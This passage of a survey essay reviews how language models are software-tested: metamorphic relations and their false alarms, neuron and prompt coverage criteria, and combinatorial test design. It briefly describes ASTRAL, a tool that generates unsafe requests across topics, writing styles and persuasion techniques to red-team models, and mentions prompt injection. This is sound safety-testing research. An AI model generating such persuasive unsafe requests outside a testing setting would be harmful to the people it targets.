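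Cho and colleagues reran all 99,099 violations nine times to see how much randomness affected the results. Counting the original run, 62% of the violations appeared in at least six of the ten runs, and 28% appeared in all ten. They conclude that randomness isn't a major concern. But the other 38% appeared in half the runs or fewer, so a violation seen in a single run is weak evidence of a lasting fault.

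Rerunning a test also cannot replace reading it. In the hand-checked sample, 21% of the real faults recurred in all ten runs, compared with 46% of the false alarms caused by a badly altered input. An altered question that no longer has its original meaning will keep getting a different answer. Rerunning is better at exposing false alarms caused by a faulty comparison of outputs, because few of those recurred every time.

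### Why false alarms persist

Altered inputs were still the most common cause of false alarms, even though language models write more grammatical sentences than the older tools did and should produce less nonsense like BERT's "on the fact". Under one relation, a misspelled word shouldn't change the answer. Hermes 2, asked to misspell a word in "What is the capital of Chile?", turned "capital" into "apitpul", which a reader might not recognise. Other changes were too small. If the output is supposed to change when keywords are removed, removing an unimportant word produces a false alarm.

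Whether a change is harmless also depends on the task. Replacing "tallest" with "highest" doesn't affect a question about a building. Replacing "great" with "superb" in a film review is harmless if the model only has to choose between "positive" and "negative". But LLMorph uses a numerical sentiment score and counts two scores as equal only if they are within 0.1, so a model can fail for correctly rating "superb" higher. Cho and colleagues gave the language model making the changes the same instructions and examples for every task, so it couldn't take this difference into account.

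Some false alarms come from errors in comparing the outputs, which better paraphrases can't prevent. In question answering, 31% of the false alarms occurred because the small model that LLMorph uses to compare free text treated "unknown" and a differently worded admission of ignorance as different answers. In relation extraction, 24% involved different answers that were both right, such as "son" and "successor" for how Charles II was related to Charles I. Natural language inference had no such errors, because a program can compare its three fixed labels exactly.

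According to Cho and colleagues, earlier metamorphic tests of language systems had reported false alarm rates of 0% to 57%. Their own rate of 38% is within that range, and they conclude that large language models make the problem neither much worse nor much better. However, their experiment isn't a fair test of how well a strong model could paraphrase. They used Hermes 2 because of limits on how fast they could send requests to GPT-4, and they didn't formally check its paraphrases. Hermes 2 was also one of the models under test.

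Terragni suggests that a company choose five to ten metamorphic relations for its product, run them whenever the model or prompt changes, and watch for a rise in the failure rate. False alarms matter less when tracking changes, because a bad test that fails every time doesn't affect the trend. But a new model may word its answers differently, which can change how often the comparison goes wrong.

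### Relations from formal logic

A tester can avoid some of these errors by choosing relations that hold exactly. In *LGMT*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) did this for logic puzzles, in which a model must say whether a conclusion is true, false or unknown given some premises. They objected to ordinary word replacement because a small change can break an argument. For example, "My car has four wheels" implies "I own a car", but "My vehicle has four wheels" doesn't.

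Their method alters a logical formula instead of an English sentence:

1. It starts with a puzzle that exists both in English and in logical notation, with a premise such as "All birds can fly", or ∀x (Bird(x) → Flies(x)).
2. It applies a law of logic that preserves the meaning. Here it produces ∀x (¬Flies(x) → ¬Bird(x)).
3. A language model translates the new formula into English: "Anything that cannot fly is not a bird."
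4. The model under test answers both versions, and the program checks that the two labels match.

Zhou and colleagues ran 3,091 such pairs on six models, the newest being GPT-5.2 from December 2025. Claude 4.5 Sonnet broke the relation least often, in 20.8% of pairs, and DeepSeek Reasoner most often, in 29.4%. GPT-5.2 broke it in 26.8%. The model answered 73.3% of the original puzzles correctly, but got both versions right in only 56.8% of pairs.

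The failure rate averaged 16% when the method repeated or reordered premises, but 33% when it replaced meaningful words with letters, as in "all objects with property P". It was 34% when the method rewrote conclusions, for example by adding an irrelevant falsehood such as "or five times five equals one". These rates can't be compared directly with LLMorph's 18%, since the tasks and relations are different, but they show that the models of 2023 and 2024 were still inconsistent, at least on puzzles like these.

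Zhou and colleagues report that only 1.38% of violations were false alarms, or 5 of a sample of 360. GPT-5.4 screened the sample first, and people inspected only the 54 cases it flagged, so the count omits any bad test that GPT-5.4 didn't flag. The screening compared the new English with the new formula, so it would miss puzzles whose original English didn't quite match the original formula. In those puzzles, two different answers could both be reasonable. The true rate is therefore probably higher than 1.38%, though it could still be far below LLMorph's 38%. Exact laws remove most of the errors in altering the input, and fixed labels remove those in comparing the outputs, but the method works only on text that someone can translate into logic.

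Other testers get an exact comparison by checking what a model's output does. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, by Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026; not the Zheng of the WeChat checker), surveys 93 studies, 70 of which test language models. One tool it covers rewords a question about a database, has a model turn both versions into database queries, and compares the results of running them. Another, for AI agents, checks whether two versions of a request lead to the same final state. For example, two differently worded requests for the same flight should produce the same booking, even if the agent's messages differ.

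### Filtering out bad tests

Where the relation can't be exact, a tester can try to discard bad inputs before running them, as AEON did in 2022. Chen and Besenk (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models*, tested small models trained for one classification task each. The largest, BART, has 406 million parameters. Their method estimates which words most influenced the model's answer, and has a language model weaken one of those words or insert a misleading one. Each new text then has to pass two checks:

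- The original must imply the new text and the new text must imply the original. A natural language inference model estimates both probabilities, and the lower one has to exceed a threshold.
- The new text must not be much less natural than the original, as measured by how much harder it is for a language model to predict.

The first check tests for implication in both directions because an edit can remove information without contradicting anything. "The acting was superb but the plot was weak" implies "The acting was superb", but not the other way round. If the two probabilities are 0.95 and 0.2, the score is the lower one, 0.2.

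This approach found 2.3 times as many "verified" failures as simpler ways of altering text, where "verified" means that the input passed the automatic checks. Chen and Besenk also report that human annotators mostly agreed that the accepted texts kept their labels. Still, their examples suggest the first check can't cleanly separate good edits from bad ones. Changing "superb" to "good" in a review scored 0.74, and changing "a fresh perspective" to "a fresh, albeit terrible, perspective" scored 0.65, even though the second edit turns praise into something close to an insult.

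### Language models as judges

A large language model could also replace LLMorph's similarity score, since it can identify "unknown" and "the text doesn't say" as equivalent. The testers in Zheng and colleagues' survey disagree about whether to trust language models as judges. Meta-Fair, a tool for finding social bias, uses them to judge whether two answers differ unfairly. MORTAR, the method for testing conversations, avoids them because they have biases of their own. Zheng and colleagues recommend using different families of models to write the tests, answer them and judge the answers, so that the three don't share the same weaknesses.

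Metamorphic relations can test the judges themselves. Ludwick and Hsiao (2026), in *SANE*, did this for judges that score a text's faithfulness to a source, fluency, coherence, professionalism or toxicity. In one test, they took a neutral summary of a council meeting and added a sentence comparing a neighbourhood association to a daycare room. The new version is more insulting, so its toxicity score should not fall:

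s(new) ≥ s(original) − ε

Here ε allows for small random differences between runs. The right relation depends on what the judge is supposed to measure. For example, extra relevant detail should lower a score for concision but can raise one for coverage. Ludwick and Hsiao therefore had Claude Opus 5 read each judge's description and design relations to suit that judge.

They then split the validity of a test into three questions, and had GPT-5.2 answer each one three times and take the majority vote:

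| Question | Share that passed |
|---|---|
| Does the relation fit what the judge should measure? | 81% of proposed relations |
| Does the new text make the intended change? | 71% of the remaining tests |
| Does the expected result apply to this text? | 99% of the remaining tests |

Multiplying the three shares gives about 57%, so about 43% of the proposed tests were unusable. Opus 5 is much newer than Hermes 2, yet GPT-5.2 judged that nearly three in ten of its texts didn't make the intended change. A tester who skipped these checks would have run the unusable tests too, and might have blamed the judge for the results.

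After filtering, 77 relations had mostly valid tests, and 31 of these exposed at least one fault in a judge. A single failed test was enough for a relation to count, so this doesn't mean the judges were wrong 40% of the time. The faithfulness tests ranked 11 models in nearly the same order as a benchmark labelled by people, with a rank correlation of 0.85, compared with 0.10 for an existing tool that uses a fixed list of tests. This is good evidence that the faithfulness tests measure something real, though Ludwick and Hsiao didn't repeat the comparison for the other four qualities. People didn't check the individual tests, and because all three votes came from GPT-5.2, voting wouldn't filter out a mistake that the model makes consistently.

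## 2024 to 2026: coverage is put to the test on language models

A tester can generate more tests from a few metamorphic relations than anyone has time to run, but still needs a way to tell when a test suite is thorough enough. Coverage criteria were meant to provide this. The researchers who proposed Mask Neuron Coverage and LeCov mostly tested their own criteria, using different methods. In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) instead ran the same experiments on a range of criteria from image testing. Lei Ma, one of the authors, had helped invent three of those criteria for DeepGauge.

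They compared seven criteria:

- neuron coverage, with thresholds of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75
- k-multisection coverage, with 10, 50 and 100 sections
- neuron boundary coverage
- strong neuron activation coverage, which counts outputs above the training range but not those below it
- NLC, which measures how the neurons in a layer vary together
- NLC+, a version of NLC that ignores any input that would lower the score
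- causal coverage, which counts the connections between neurons along which the tests reveal an influence

The abstract mentions only six, apparently because it doesn't list NLC+ separately. The different thresholds and section counts make eleven configurations. Most results cover three models, which gives 33 combinations of configuration and model. BERT is an encoder, which turns a whole text into numbers that a classifier can use. Llama 2 is a decoder, which generates text one token at a time. Google's T5 has both an encoder and a decoder.

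LeCov counts a neuron as covered if its output passes the threshold at any step of an answer, but Ren and colleagues first average each neuron's outputs over all the tokens. Averaging saves computation, but it can hide a strong response to a single word. For example, if a neuron's output is 0.9 on one word of a ten-word sentence and 0 on the rest, its average is 0.09, so it counts as uncovered at all three thresholds, even though that word may be the one that matters.

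### Errors or just new inputs?

Ren and colleagues used a control group to separate the effect of errors from that of a larger test suite, which the DeepGauge experiment had mixed up:

1. They chose 5,000 texts that the model classified correctly, with equal numbers from each class.
2. They altered these texts with attack programs until the model changed its answer. This gave 5,000 erroneous inputs.
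3. They made similar small alterations that left the model's answer unchanged. This gave 5,000 noisy inputs.
4. They added each altered set to the original texts separately and compared the increase in coverage.

In one example, misspelling "How" as "Htow" in a question left the model's answer unchanged, while misspelling "medicine" as "medicwne" changed it. If coverage responds to errors, misspellings that change the answer should raise it more than those that don't.

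Erroneous inputs raised coverage slightly more than noisy inputs did. The average difference is 0.32 percentage points in the paper's main finding, 0.28 in its running text, and about 0.23 when calculated from its published table. In that table, noisy inputs raise coverage by about 4.6 points on average and erroneous inputs by about 4.8. Nearly all of the increase therefore comes from adding new texts, whether or not the model gets them wrong.

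The small difference is probably real. Ren and colleagues repeated the comparison on five samples, and it was statistically significant in 16 of the 26 cases where coverage had room to change. Some differences were also larger than the average. For decoders, neuron coverage with a threshold of 0.75 rose by 4.1 points with erroneous inputs and 1.9 with noisy ones, while causal coverage rose by 0.6 and 0.1 points respectively. Causal coverage starts at only about 1% to 3%, so even a large relative change hardly affects an average across all the criteria. It may deserve more attention than the average difference alone would justify, although its advantage was much smaller for T5.

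Some of the model's changed answers in the erroneous set may also have been right, because one of the attack programs, TextFooler, often changes a sentence's meaning.

Adding 5,000 erroneous inputs lowered the NLC score for every model and every attack, which confirms on language models the objection that an extra test can reduce the score. NLC+ avoids this by skipping inputs that would lower the score, but its score then depends on the order of the tests, which violates the other property that Kim, Humbatova and colleagues considered essential.

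### Variety and balance

Coverage did better at recognising a varied test suite. Ren and colleagues compared the 5,000 original texts with two suites that they had built from a small subset of them. They filled the first suite up to 5,000 texts with slightly altered copies, for instance by replacing "really" with "truly". The second contained even more copies, so it was larger than the original suite but much more repetitive. (The paper gives the size of the subset as a tenth of the original texts in one place and as 100 texts in another.)

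A good criterion should score the original suite highest, the larger repetitive suite second and the smaller repetitive suite lowest. The larger suite helps show whether a criterion only measures size, since such a criterion would score it highest.

The scores were in the right order in 26 of 33 cases for classification and 18 of 22 for translation and summarisation. (The paper gives the combined result as 44 of 56, but its tables contain only 55 cases.) Three different scores in random order would be right one time in six, so this is much better than chance. Most of the failures involved NLC, NLC+ or neuron coverage with a low threshold. At a threshold of 0.25, all three suites covered 100% of BERT's neurons, so their scores could not be ranked.

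The test of balance used three other suites: 2,500 texts from one class, 5,000 from the same class, and 5,000 split equally between two classes. The scores should rise in that order, and they did in 30 of 33 cases. For BERT, neuron coverage with a threshold of 0.75 rose from 59.0% to 67.5% when the number of texts doubled, and to 83.0% when half of the 5,000 came from a second class.

These results show that coverage measures something about variety, but the differences between the suites were extreme. A tester rarely needs a neural measurement to notice that a suite consists of near-copies or has no negative reviews. A program that compares texts can find the copies, and a tester can find the missing class by counting labels, or the model's predictions if there are no labels. Ren and colleagues didn't compare coverage with these simple checks. Choosing between two suites that both look varied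 would be harder and more useful.

### Guiding the search for failures

Coverage could also help to generate tests. Ren and colleagues started with 1,000 texts and altered them by replacing words with synonyms, changing tenses or repeating words. The search guided by coverage kept an altered text for further changes if that text raised coverage. Each search stopped after generating 10,000 texts.

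| What guided the search | Texts that changed the model's answer, of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Nothing (random changes) | 1,589 |
| Neuron coverage | 1,604 |
| Strong neuron activation coverage | 1,801 |
| Neuron boundary coverage | 1,815 |
| All three | 2,045 |

The abstract reports that guidance produced 4.56% more adversarial samples. This is a rise of 4.56 percentage points, from 15.89% with random changes to 20.45%, and it applies only when the search uses all three criteria together. That search found 29% more failures than random changes. The introduction gives the increase as 3.35%, which matches no figure in the results. A search guided by neuron coverage alone found only 15 more failures than random changes.

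Even the gain of 29% may not come from coverage. The random method apparently altered only the original texts, while the guided search also made further changes to texts it had already altered. A text with several changes is more likely to get a different answer, but also to have a different meaning. Using three criteria at once would strengthen this effect, because the search kept a text if it raised coverage under any of them. A fairer baseline would keep the same number of altered texts for further changes, but choose them at random.

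The guided runs took 97 to 265 seconds on classification, and from 36 minutes to more than two hours on translation and summarisation. Ren and colleagues don't give a time for random changes, so it's unclear which method finds more failures per hour.

### The cost of counting neurons

Some criteria are hard to compute on a large language model. K-multisection and boundary coverage need the range of each neuron's output, which takes one pass through the training data to find. That is manageable for 60,000 images of digits but not for the enormous collections of text used to train these models. Outside testers usually don't have that text either.

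Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models* (not the Zhou and Li of the logic puzzles), assessed which criteria were practical:

| Criterion | What it requires | Practical? |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | whether each neuron passes a threshold | yes |
| Top-k neuron coverage | which neurons are the most active in each layer | yes |
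| NLC | how each pair of neurons in a layer varies together | yes, if the tester doesn't start from the training data |
| k-multisection, boundary and strong activation coverage | each neuron's range on all the training data | no |
| Surprise coverage | activation traces for all the training data | no |
| Causal coverage | which neurons influence which others | no |

They report that the internal values for 8,000 queries took up 5.2 terabytes, or about 650 megabytes per query. They estimate that these queries were 0.0002% of the training data. At the same rate, the values for the full training data would fill 2.6 million terabytes.

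Storage is an obstacle for the original surprise measures because they compare each new trace with the training traces. It is less of a problem for k-multisection coverage, because a tester only needs to keep a running minimum and maximum for each neuron. The obstacle for k-multisection coverage is the time needed to rerun the model on all the training data.

Ren and colleagues nevertheless computed k-multisection, boundary and strong activation coverage. They apparently estimated the ranges from a limited sample, since they say they chose sample sizes of 1,000 and 5,000 by judgement and call for better ways to pick this data. They also computed causal coverage, but only on three layers.

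Estimating each neuron's normal range from a small sample changes what boundary coverage measures. On Llama 2, the 5,000 ordinary texts, all of which the model classified correctly, reached 45% of the boundary regions, compared with 9.1% for ordinary test images in the DeepGauge experiment on digits. The networks are very different, but a likely reason for the gap is that the sample missed much of each neuron's normal range. If so, many outputs counted as outside the training range are outside only the sample's range.

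Criteria that combine neurons need even more computing resources. NLC needs a table of 16 million entries for a layer of 4,000 neurons, and doubling the number of neurons quadruples the table. DeepCT, described in *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), counts combinations of neuron activations. If each neuron is either on or off, 4,000 neurons have about 32 million combinations in pairs and 85 billion in groups of three.

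Zhou and colleagues also found that coverage differs between ordinary and hostile prompts. This suggests that coverage can show differences in what a model is doing, even if it is a poor measure of how thoroughly the model has been tested. *RACC* (2026) applies this idea to safety testing, but replaces individual neurons with patterns of internal activity that represent chosen safety concepts.

### Covering the requirements in a prompt

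A tester who learns that a neuron is uncovered doesn't know what sentence to write next. An uncovered requirement is easier to act on. CheckList's table of capabilities was a step toward measuring coverage of requirements, although it had no coverage score.

*Prompt Coverage Adequacy* (Tambon, Chenouard and colleagues, 2026) defines such a score for prompts. The software under test is a program that a language model has written from a prompt, not the model itself. The score is the share of the prompt's requirements that the program's tests address.

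Their example is a prompt for a function called `rounded_avg`, with three requirements:

1. Compute the average of the integers from n through m.
2. Round it to the nearest integer and convert it to binary.
3. Return −1 if n is greater than m.

A language model might write a function that meets the first two requirements but omits the third. Tests on (1, 5) and (7, 13) would pass and execute every line. Code coverage would be 100%, because the missing check has no line to execute. For the input (7, 5), the function should return −1, but the faulty version returns a binary zero. Without a test for this input, prompt coverage is two out of three, or 67%, and the tester can see which requirement is untested.

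The difficult part is deciding automatically which test addresses which requirement. Tambon and colleagues use a second language model whose internals they can access:

1. A program splits the prompt into separate requirements.
2. The language model estimates the probability p that a test agrees with the whole prompt. Its surprise is −log p, which is low when p is high. (This is unrelated to surprise adequacy.)
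3. The program makes the model pay more attention to one requirement and calculates the surprise again.
4. If the surprise falls by more than a set amount, the test covers that requirement.

In symbols, with H for the surprise, T for the test, R for all the requirements and Rᵢ⁺ for the emphasised one, the test covers requirement i if:

H(T | … Rᵢ⁺ …) − H(T | R) < τ

The threshold τ is zero or slightly negative, to allow for random variation. Suppose p is 0.6 for the test with the input (7, 5), and rises to 0.8 when the model focuses on the third requirement. The surprise falls from 0.51 to 0.22, so if τ is −0.1, the test covers the third requirement. If focusing on the second requirement lowers p to 0.5, the surprise rises to 0.69, and the test doesn't cover the second requirement.

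Tambon and colleagues tried the method on short Python problems from two collections, HumanEval+ and LiveCodeBench. Test suites with higher prompt coverage were more likely to detect a fault, even among suites of the same size. For suites of three tests, going from no prompt coverage to full coverage raised the estimated chance of detection by 7 to 39 percentage points, depending on the problems and the model used to measure coverage. The effect was smaller for larger suites.

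They then asked GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, to write extra tests for faulty programs. In one condition, they gave it the faulty code with the unexecuted lines marked, and in the other, the original prompt with the uncovered requirements marked.

| | Code coverage | Prompt coverage |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+: tests triggered the fault | 54 of 88 | 81 of 88 |
| HumanEval+: tests detected the fault | 16 of 88 (18.2%) | 43 of 88 (48.9%) |
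| LiveCodeBench: tests triggered the fault | 35 of 68 | 52 of 68 |
| LiveCodeBench: tests detected the fault | 16 of 68 (23.5%) | 39 of 68 (57.4%) |

A test triggers a fault if the faulty program and a correct one behave differently on its input. It detects the fault only if its expected output is also right, so that the correct program passes and the faulty one fails. With code coverage, the tests often triggered the fault but had the wrong expected output. The model had read faulty code, so it could easily treat that code's behaviour as correct.

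Much of the gain may therefore come from showing the model the requirements rather than from marking the uncovered ones. A third condition, with the original prompt and no marks, would have separated the two effects. The methods also found partly different faults. On HumanEval+, prompt coverage found 31 that code coverage missed, and missed four that code coverage found.

In principle, a tester could apply the same idea to a chatbot, whose developer's prompt may contain dozens of instructions. *PromptPex* (2025) describes a tool that tests language models against the instructions in a prompt. The tool extracts a description of valid inputs and a list of rules for the output, then generates tests and checks whether the model's answers obey the rules. For example, if a prompt tells a model to sort reviews and reply with a single word, one rule would be that the answer must be one word long.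 The researchers tried the tool on 22 prompts and four models, and judged its tests by how often they made a model break a rule.

### Covering topics and writing styles

Safety test suites have similar gaps. Existing collections of unsafe requests cover some topics heavily and others hardly at all. Ugarte, Valle and colleagues (2025) point out in *ASTRAL* that only one of 839 drug-related entries in one dataset mentions fentanyl, the leading cause of drug-related deaths.

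The testing tool ASTRAL combines 14 topics, six writing styles and five persuasion techniques, which gives 420 combinations. One combination might be a request about financial crime, written in slang, that cites an expert. A language model writes the same number of requests for each combination, a second model answers them, and a third judges whether the answers are safe. *Early External Safety Testing of OpenAI's o3-mini* (2025) used ASTRAL to test the model before its release.

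ASTRAL found nearly twice as many unsafe answers as existing datasets did with the same number of tests. Covering the table may not be the reason, because ASTRAL also searched the web for recent events and gave its test writer examples of requests that had already produced unsafe answers. Either could have increased the number of failures without any coverage criterion.

### Combinations of features

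A table of all combinations quickly becomes too large as testers add features. Researchers at BMW and the Technical University of Munich faced this problem with in-car assistants, which might respond to a request for an Italian restaurant rated at least 4 by suggesting a Chinese one or inventing a restaurant. Their paper, *STELLAR* (Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026), describes such requests by their content (such as cuisine, price and parking), style (such as politeness and slang) and disturbances (such as missing words or "hm"). This gives 11,664,000 combinations, which would take 675 days to run at five seconds per test.

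Software testers have a standard remedy, which is to cover every combination of a few features at a time. Suppose there are three features with two values each. Covering all eight combinations takes eight tests, but these four contain every possible pair of values:

| Test | Place | Style | Disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | restaurant | polite | none |
| 2 | restaurant | slang | missing word |
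| 3 | bar | polite | missing word |
| 4 | bar | slang | none |

This is full two-way coverage. It will expose any fault that always occurs with a particular pair of values, such as slang and a missing word, but will miss one that requires three values at once, such as a fault that occurs only when someone asks for a bar in slang with a word missing. Four-way coverage applies the same rule to every group of four features.

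Sorokin and colleagues compared this approach with a search that ignores coverage. Their tool, STELLAR, starts with random requests and scores the assistant's responses. It then combines and alters the features of the requests that got the worst responses, for example by swapping their cuisines. STELLAR found, on average, 2.5 times as many failures as the other methods. In the safety tests, ASTRAL found more failures than both random and four-way testing on only two of six models. The three methods otherwise found similar numbers of failures.

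In *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications*, Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues (2026) repeated their comparison on a larger scale, running over a million tests and adding assistants that control windows, lights and heating. They also changed the search to favour requests unlike those that had already caused failures. To count kinds of failure, they grouped failures with similar texts and took samples of the same size from each method. The table averages the results over the models they tested.

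| System | Failures: four-way | Failures: random | Failures: varied search | Kinds: four-way | Kinds: random | Kinds: varied search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 83 | 77 | 120 | 61% | 65% | 58% |
| Navigation, open-source | 48 | 50 | 91 | 85% | 82% | 86% |
| Navigation, BMW | 122 | 125 | 147 | 94% | 94% | 99% |
| Car control, open-source | 57 | 25 | 50 | 28% | 54% | 50% |
| Car control, BMW | 138 | 144 | 147 | 95% | 96% | 96% |

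Four-way coverage found about as many failures as random testing on four of the five systems. On the open-source car control system, it found more than twice as many failures as random testing but only about half as many kinds of failure. Many of those failures were therefore probably variations on the same few problems.

This is fairly strong evidence that combination coverage offers little advantage here, but there are two complications. First, two hours may not have been enough to finish a four-way suite, because each run had about 900 tests and four features with five values each already have 625 combinations. Second, a language model, GPT-4o-mini, judged many of the responses. A search that favours low scores can also favour requests on which the judge is wrong, which would inflate the search's count of failures.

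Full coverage also depends on how the tester divides the inputs into features. *M³-Test* (2026) discusses this for systems that answer questions about pictures. Suppose a tester can alter the picture in three ways, each at three strengths, and can do the same to the question. If the tester treats "version of the picture" and "version of the question" as two features with nine values each, two-way coverage takes 81 tests. If the kind and strength of each alteration are separate features, there are four features with three values each, and nine tests are enough. Both suites have 100% two-way coverage, but one is nine times as large as the other. *M³-Test* therefore assesses a suite by the failures it exposes as well as by its coverage.

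Another option is to predict the results of the missing tests. In *TESTIFAI*, Arif, Botoeva and colleagues (2026) measure how accurate a classifier remains when they alter its inputs in several ways at once. Three kinds of alteration, each with six levels from none to severe, give 6³ = 216 combinations. One leaves the input unchanged, 15 use one alteration, 75 use two and 125 use all three. Their tool, TestifAI, tests combinations with one or two alterations and predicts the results for the rest.

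If the alterations had independent effects, accuracy under a combination could be predicted by multiplication. A classifier that is right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time under three separate alterations would be right 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 50.4% of the time under all three. Because alterations can interact, TestifAI instead trains a small model on the results for one and two alterations to make the predictions. Its estimate of overall accuracy had an error below 7%, and it needed 60% to 80% fewer runs of the classifier. Only one of the five experiments used text, and the other four used images. Even when the overall estimate is accurate, the classifier can do very badly on a particular combination, which a tester would want to find.

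## Whether the gap has closed, and what explains it

By 2026, language models had become the main subject of AI research at software engineering conferences. The gap Borg and colleagues described in 2022 has narrowed in some parts of the field and hardly changed in others. No published study seems to compare testing papers on language with those on images or driving after 2022, so the evidence consists of partial counts.

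### Counts after 2022

In *Are We Just Applying LLMs?*, Saghi, Sabouri and Chattopadhyay (2026) classified 4,790 research papers from ICSE, FSE and ASE between 2018 and 2026, excluding ASE 2026 because its proceedings weren't available. One of their 22 topics, quality assurance for AI systems, had 157 papers from 2018 to 2022 and 192 from 2023 onwards. The average rose from about 31 papers a year in the first period to about 52 in the three complete years from 2023 to 2025.

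Quality assurance for AI nevertheless fell from 25.3% to 14.6% of AI papers, because other AI research, especially on generating code, grew much faster. The drop therefore doesn't mean that testers lost interest. The conferences also grew, from about 449 papers a year to 671, and quality assurance for AI rose only from 7.0% to 7.7% of all their papers.

The topic doesn't separate language models from image classifiers or cars, but other figures suggest that language accounts for much of the growth. From 2023 onwards, 90 papers addressed a problem that earlier papers had not. Of these, 50 concerned the reliability or security of language models and agents, including hallucinations and prompt injection (instructions planted in text that the model reads). The number of papers on other kinds of deep learning rose until 2022 and then fell.

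These figures are approximate. Saghi and colleagues counted a paper under language models whether it tested one or used one as a tool, so a paper that uses a language model to invent traffic situations for a car would count. They also had a language model classify the papers from their titles and abstracts. On a sample, the model agreed with each of two human coders about the topic in 67% to 82% of cases, while the two coders agreed with each other in 66%.

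Research on agents, which are language models that use tools and carry out multi-step tasks, has grown much faster. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers one paper from 2023, 28 from 2024, 127 from 2025 and 199 from the part of 2026 before the search ended. Of these 355 papers, 215 deal with testing and assurance. Ge and colleagues searched well beyond software engineering, so the total doesn't measure the software testing community's output. They also excluded 1,043 relevant preprints because they found no evidence of formal publication.

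For driving, Lou, Deng and colleagues searched 28 software engineering venues for *Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2022) and found 42 papers on testing. More recent reviews don't provide a comparable figure. *From Research to Practice* (2026) reports 1,230 papers from 2016 to 2026, but these are search hits for one question about driving tests, and only 16 met the criteria for inclusion. Driving research is also spread across many venues. *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) covers only one approach, but the papers it reviews come from 39 venues in AI, robotics, transport and software engineering.

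| Count | Subject | Years | Venues | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saghi and colleagues | quality assurance for any AI system | 2018–2022 | ICSE, FSE, ASE | 157 |
| Saghi and colleagues | quality assurance for any AI system | 2023–2026, incomplete | ICSE, FSE, ASE | 192 |
| Lou and colleagues | testing driving systems | up to about 2022 | 28 in software engineering | 42 |
| Cho and colleagues | metamorphic testing of language systems | up to June 2024 | any | 44 |
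| Ge and colleagues | testing and assurance of agents | 2023–2026, incomplete | any | 215 |

The counting rules differ too much to calculate a ratio of language papers to driving papers, but the counts do give a sense of scale. If only one in five of the 215 papers on agents came from software engineering venues, that would be 43, about as many as Lou and colleagues found on driving. Driving research has presumably also grown since 2022, so language research may not be ahead, but language papers are unlikely to still be rare.

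### Image datasets are still the default

Much less has changed in research on general methods for testing neural networks. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* reviews 89 papers on coverage from October 2017 to April 2025. Of these, 64 use MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, 48 use the small photographs of CIFAR-10, and 25 use ImageNet. The most common network is LeNet, a small digit recogniser, which appears in 50 papers. Text is rare, even though the review counts source code as text. The review may have missed some papers on language, because its search terms included "deep learning" and "neural network" but not "language model".

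Recent comparisons of test generators also rely on images. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) compared three kinds of generative AI for producing test images. *Towards Assessing Deep Learning Test Input Generators* (Mzoughi, Haj Yahmed and colleagues, 2025) compared four test generators on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Collections of real bugs in deep learning software, which researchers use to evaluate debugging tools, show a similar pattern. *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks* (2024) reports that 71.5% of the faults it examined came from classification tasks, mostly involving simple datasets such as MNIST and CIFAR-10. It mentions only one fault from text generation.

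Test prioritisation for text has made some progress. In *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026; not the Li who criticised coverage in 2019) tried a new method on four image datasets and two text datasets, one of news articles and one of Wikipedia entries. In both text tasks, BERT sorts each text into one of a few fixed classes, so neither involves open-ended output.

### Stated and inferred causes

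Researchers have named several obstacles to testing language systems. Borg and colleagues mentioned the discrete nature of language and the difficulty of judging a dialogue model's replies. Ren and colleagues pointed to the size of transformers and the need to see inside them. Giray reported that some researchers see a rift between software engineering and machine learning. These remarks mostly concern why the work is difficult or who does it, and none of these researchers tested whether the obstacles kept software testers away. The influence of convenient datasets and the car industry is an inference from what researchers chose to test.

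### Convenient datasets and models

If convenience explains the gap, we would expect researchers to keep using familiar image datasets even when their method isn't specific to images, and they largely have. Mzoughi and colleagues chose their datasets and networks partly because the literature already had established results for them. Li and colleagues took all their networks from earlier studies or public collections to make the comparison with other methods fair.

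The need to compare a new method with existing ones makes it harder for researchers to switch from images to text. Li and colleagues compared their method with 23 others, but the published programs for RTS, PRIMA and CertPri didn't work with BERT, and NSS has no text results either. A researcher who used only text would have fewer methods to compare with and might find it harder to persuade reviewers that a new one is better. Each new image paper then adds results that the next researcher will want to match.

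Dataset size is a weaker explanation, because small text datasets are easy to find. The news dataset that Li and colleagues used has 7,600 test articles in four classes, compared with 10,000 test images in ten classes for MNIST. Anyone can download a version of BERT already trained on the news articles. Images had a greater advantage in 2017, before BERT existed, because a tester could train LeNet on MNIST in minutes. Convenience therefore explains fairly well why testers first chose images, and the habit of comparing results with earlier papers helps explain why they kept using them.

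### One word can reverse the meaning

If the discrete nature of language were the main cause of the lag, it should have held back testing methods that alter text, but methods that only select from existing texts should have been as common as methods that select from existing images. Testing of audio systems should also have been common, because a tester can change a recording's volume slightly.

Neither prediction fits well. Prioritisation works on unaltered inputs, yet its standard datasets are still mostly images. Li and colleagues' method works about as well on text as on images. They scored it by how early it ranked the misclassified inputs, where higher is better and a random order scores about 50. On unaltered test sets, it scored 86.3 on news articles and 95.6 on Wikipedia entries, compared with 78.8 to 90.9 on the four image datasets. Audio is rare too, and *Coverage-Guided Testing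 for Deep Learning Models* lists it among the kinds of data that have received little attention.

Discreteness does make altered text less reliable. In the experiments by Huang and colleagues and by Cho and colleagues, about 40% of the reported failures were false alarms, often because the changed sentence no longer meant the same thing. But altered images can have this problem too. Maryam and colleagues point out that an altered image of a 9 may no longer look like a 9, or like any digit, and that existing generators often don't account for this. They collected 364 human assessments to check their own images. Newer image generators change a compressed description of the image rather than individual pixels. A small change to that description can alter the image's style or shape, so testers who use these generators have a version of the problem that text testers have always had.

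The discreteness of text is therefore a good explanation for the high rate of false alarms in language testing, but not for the small number of papers.

### No single right answer

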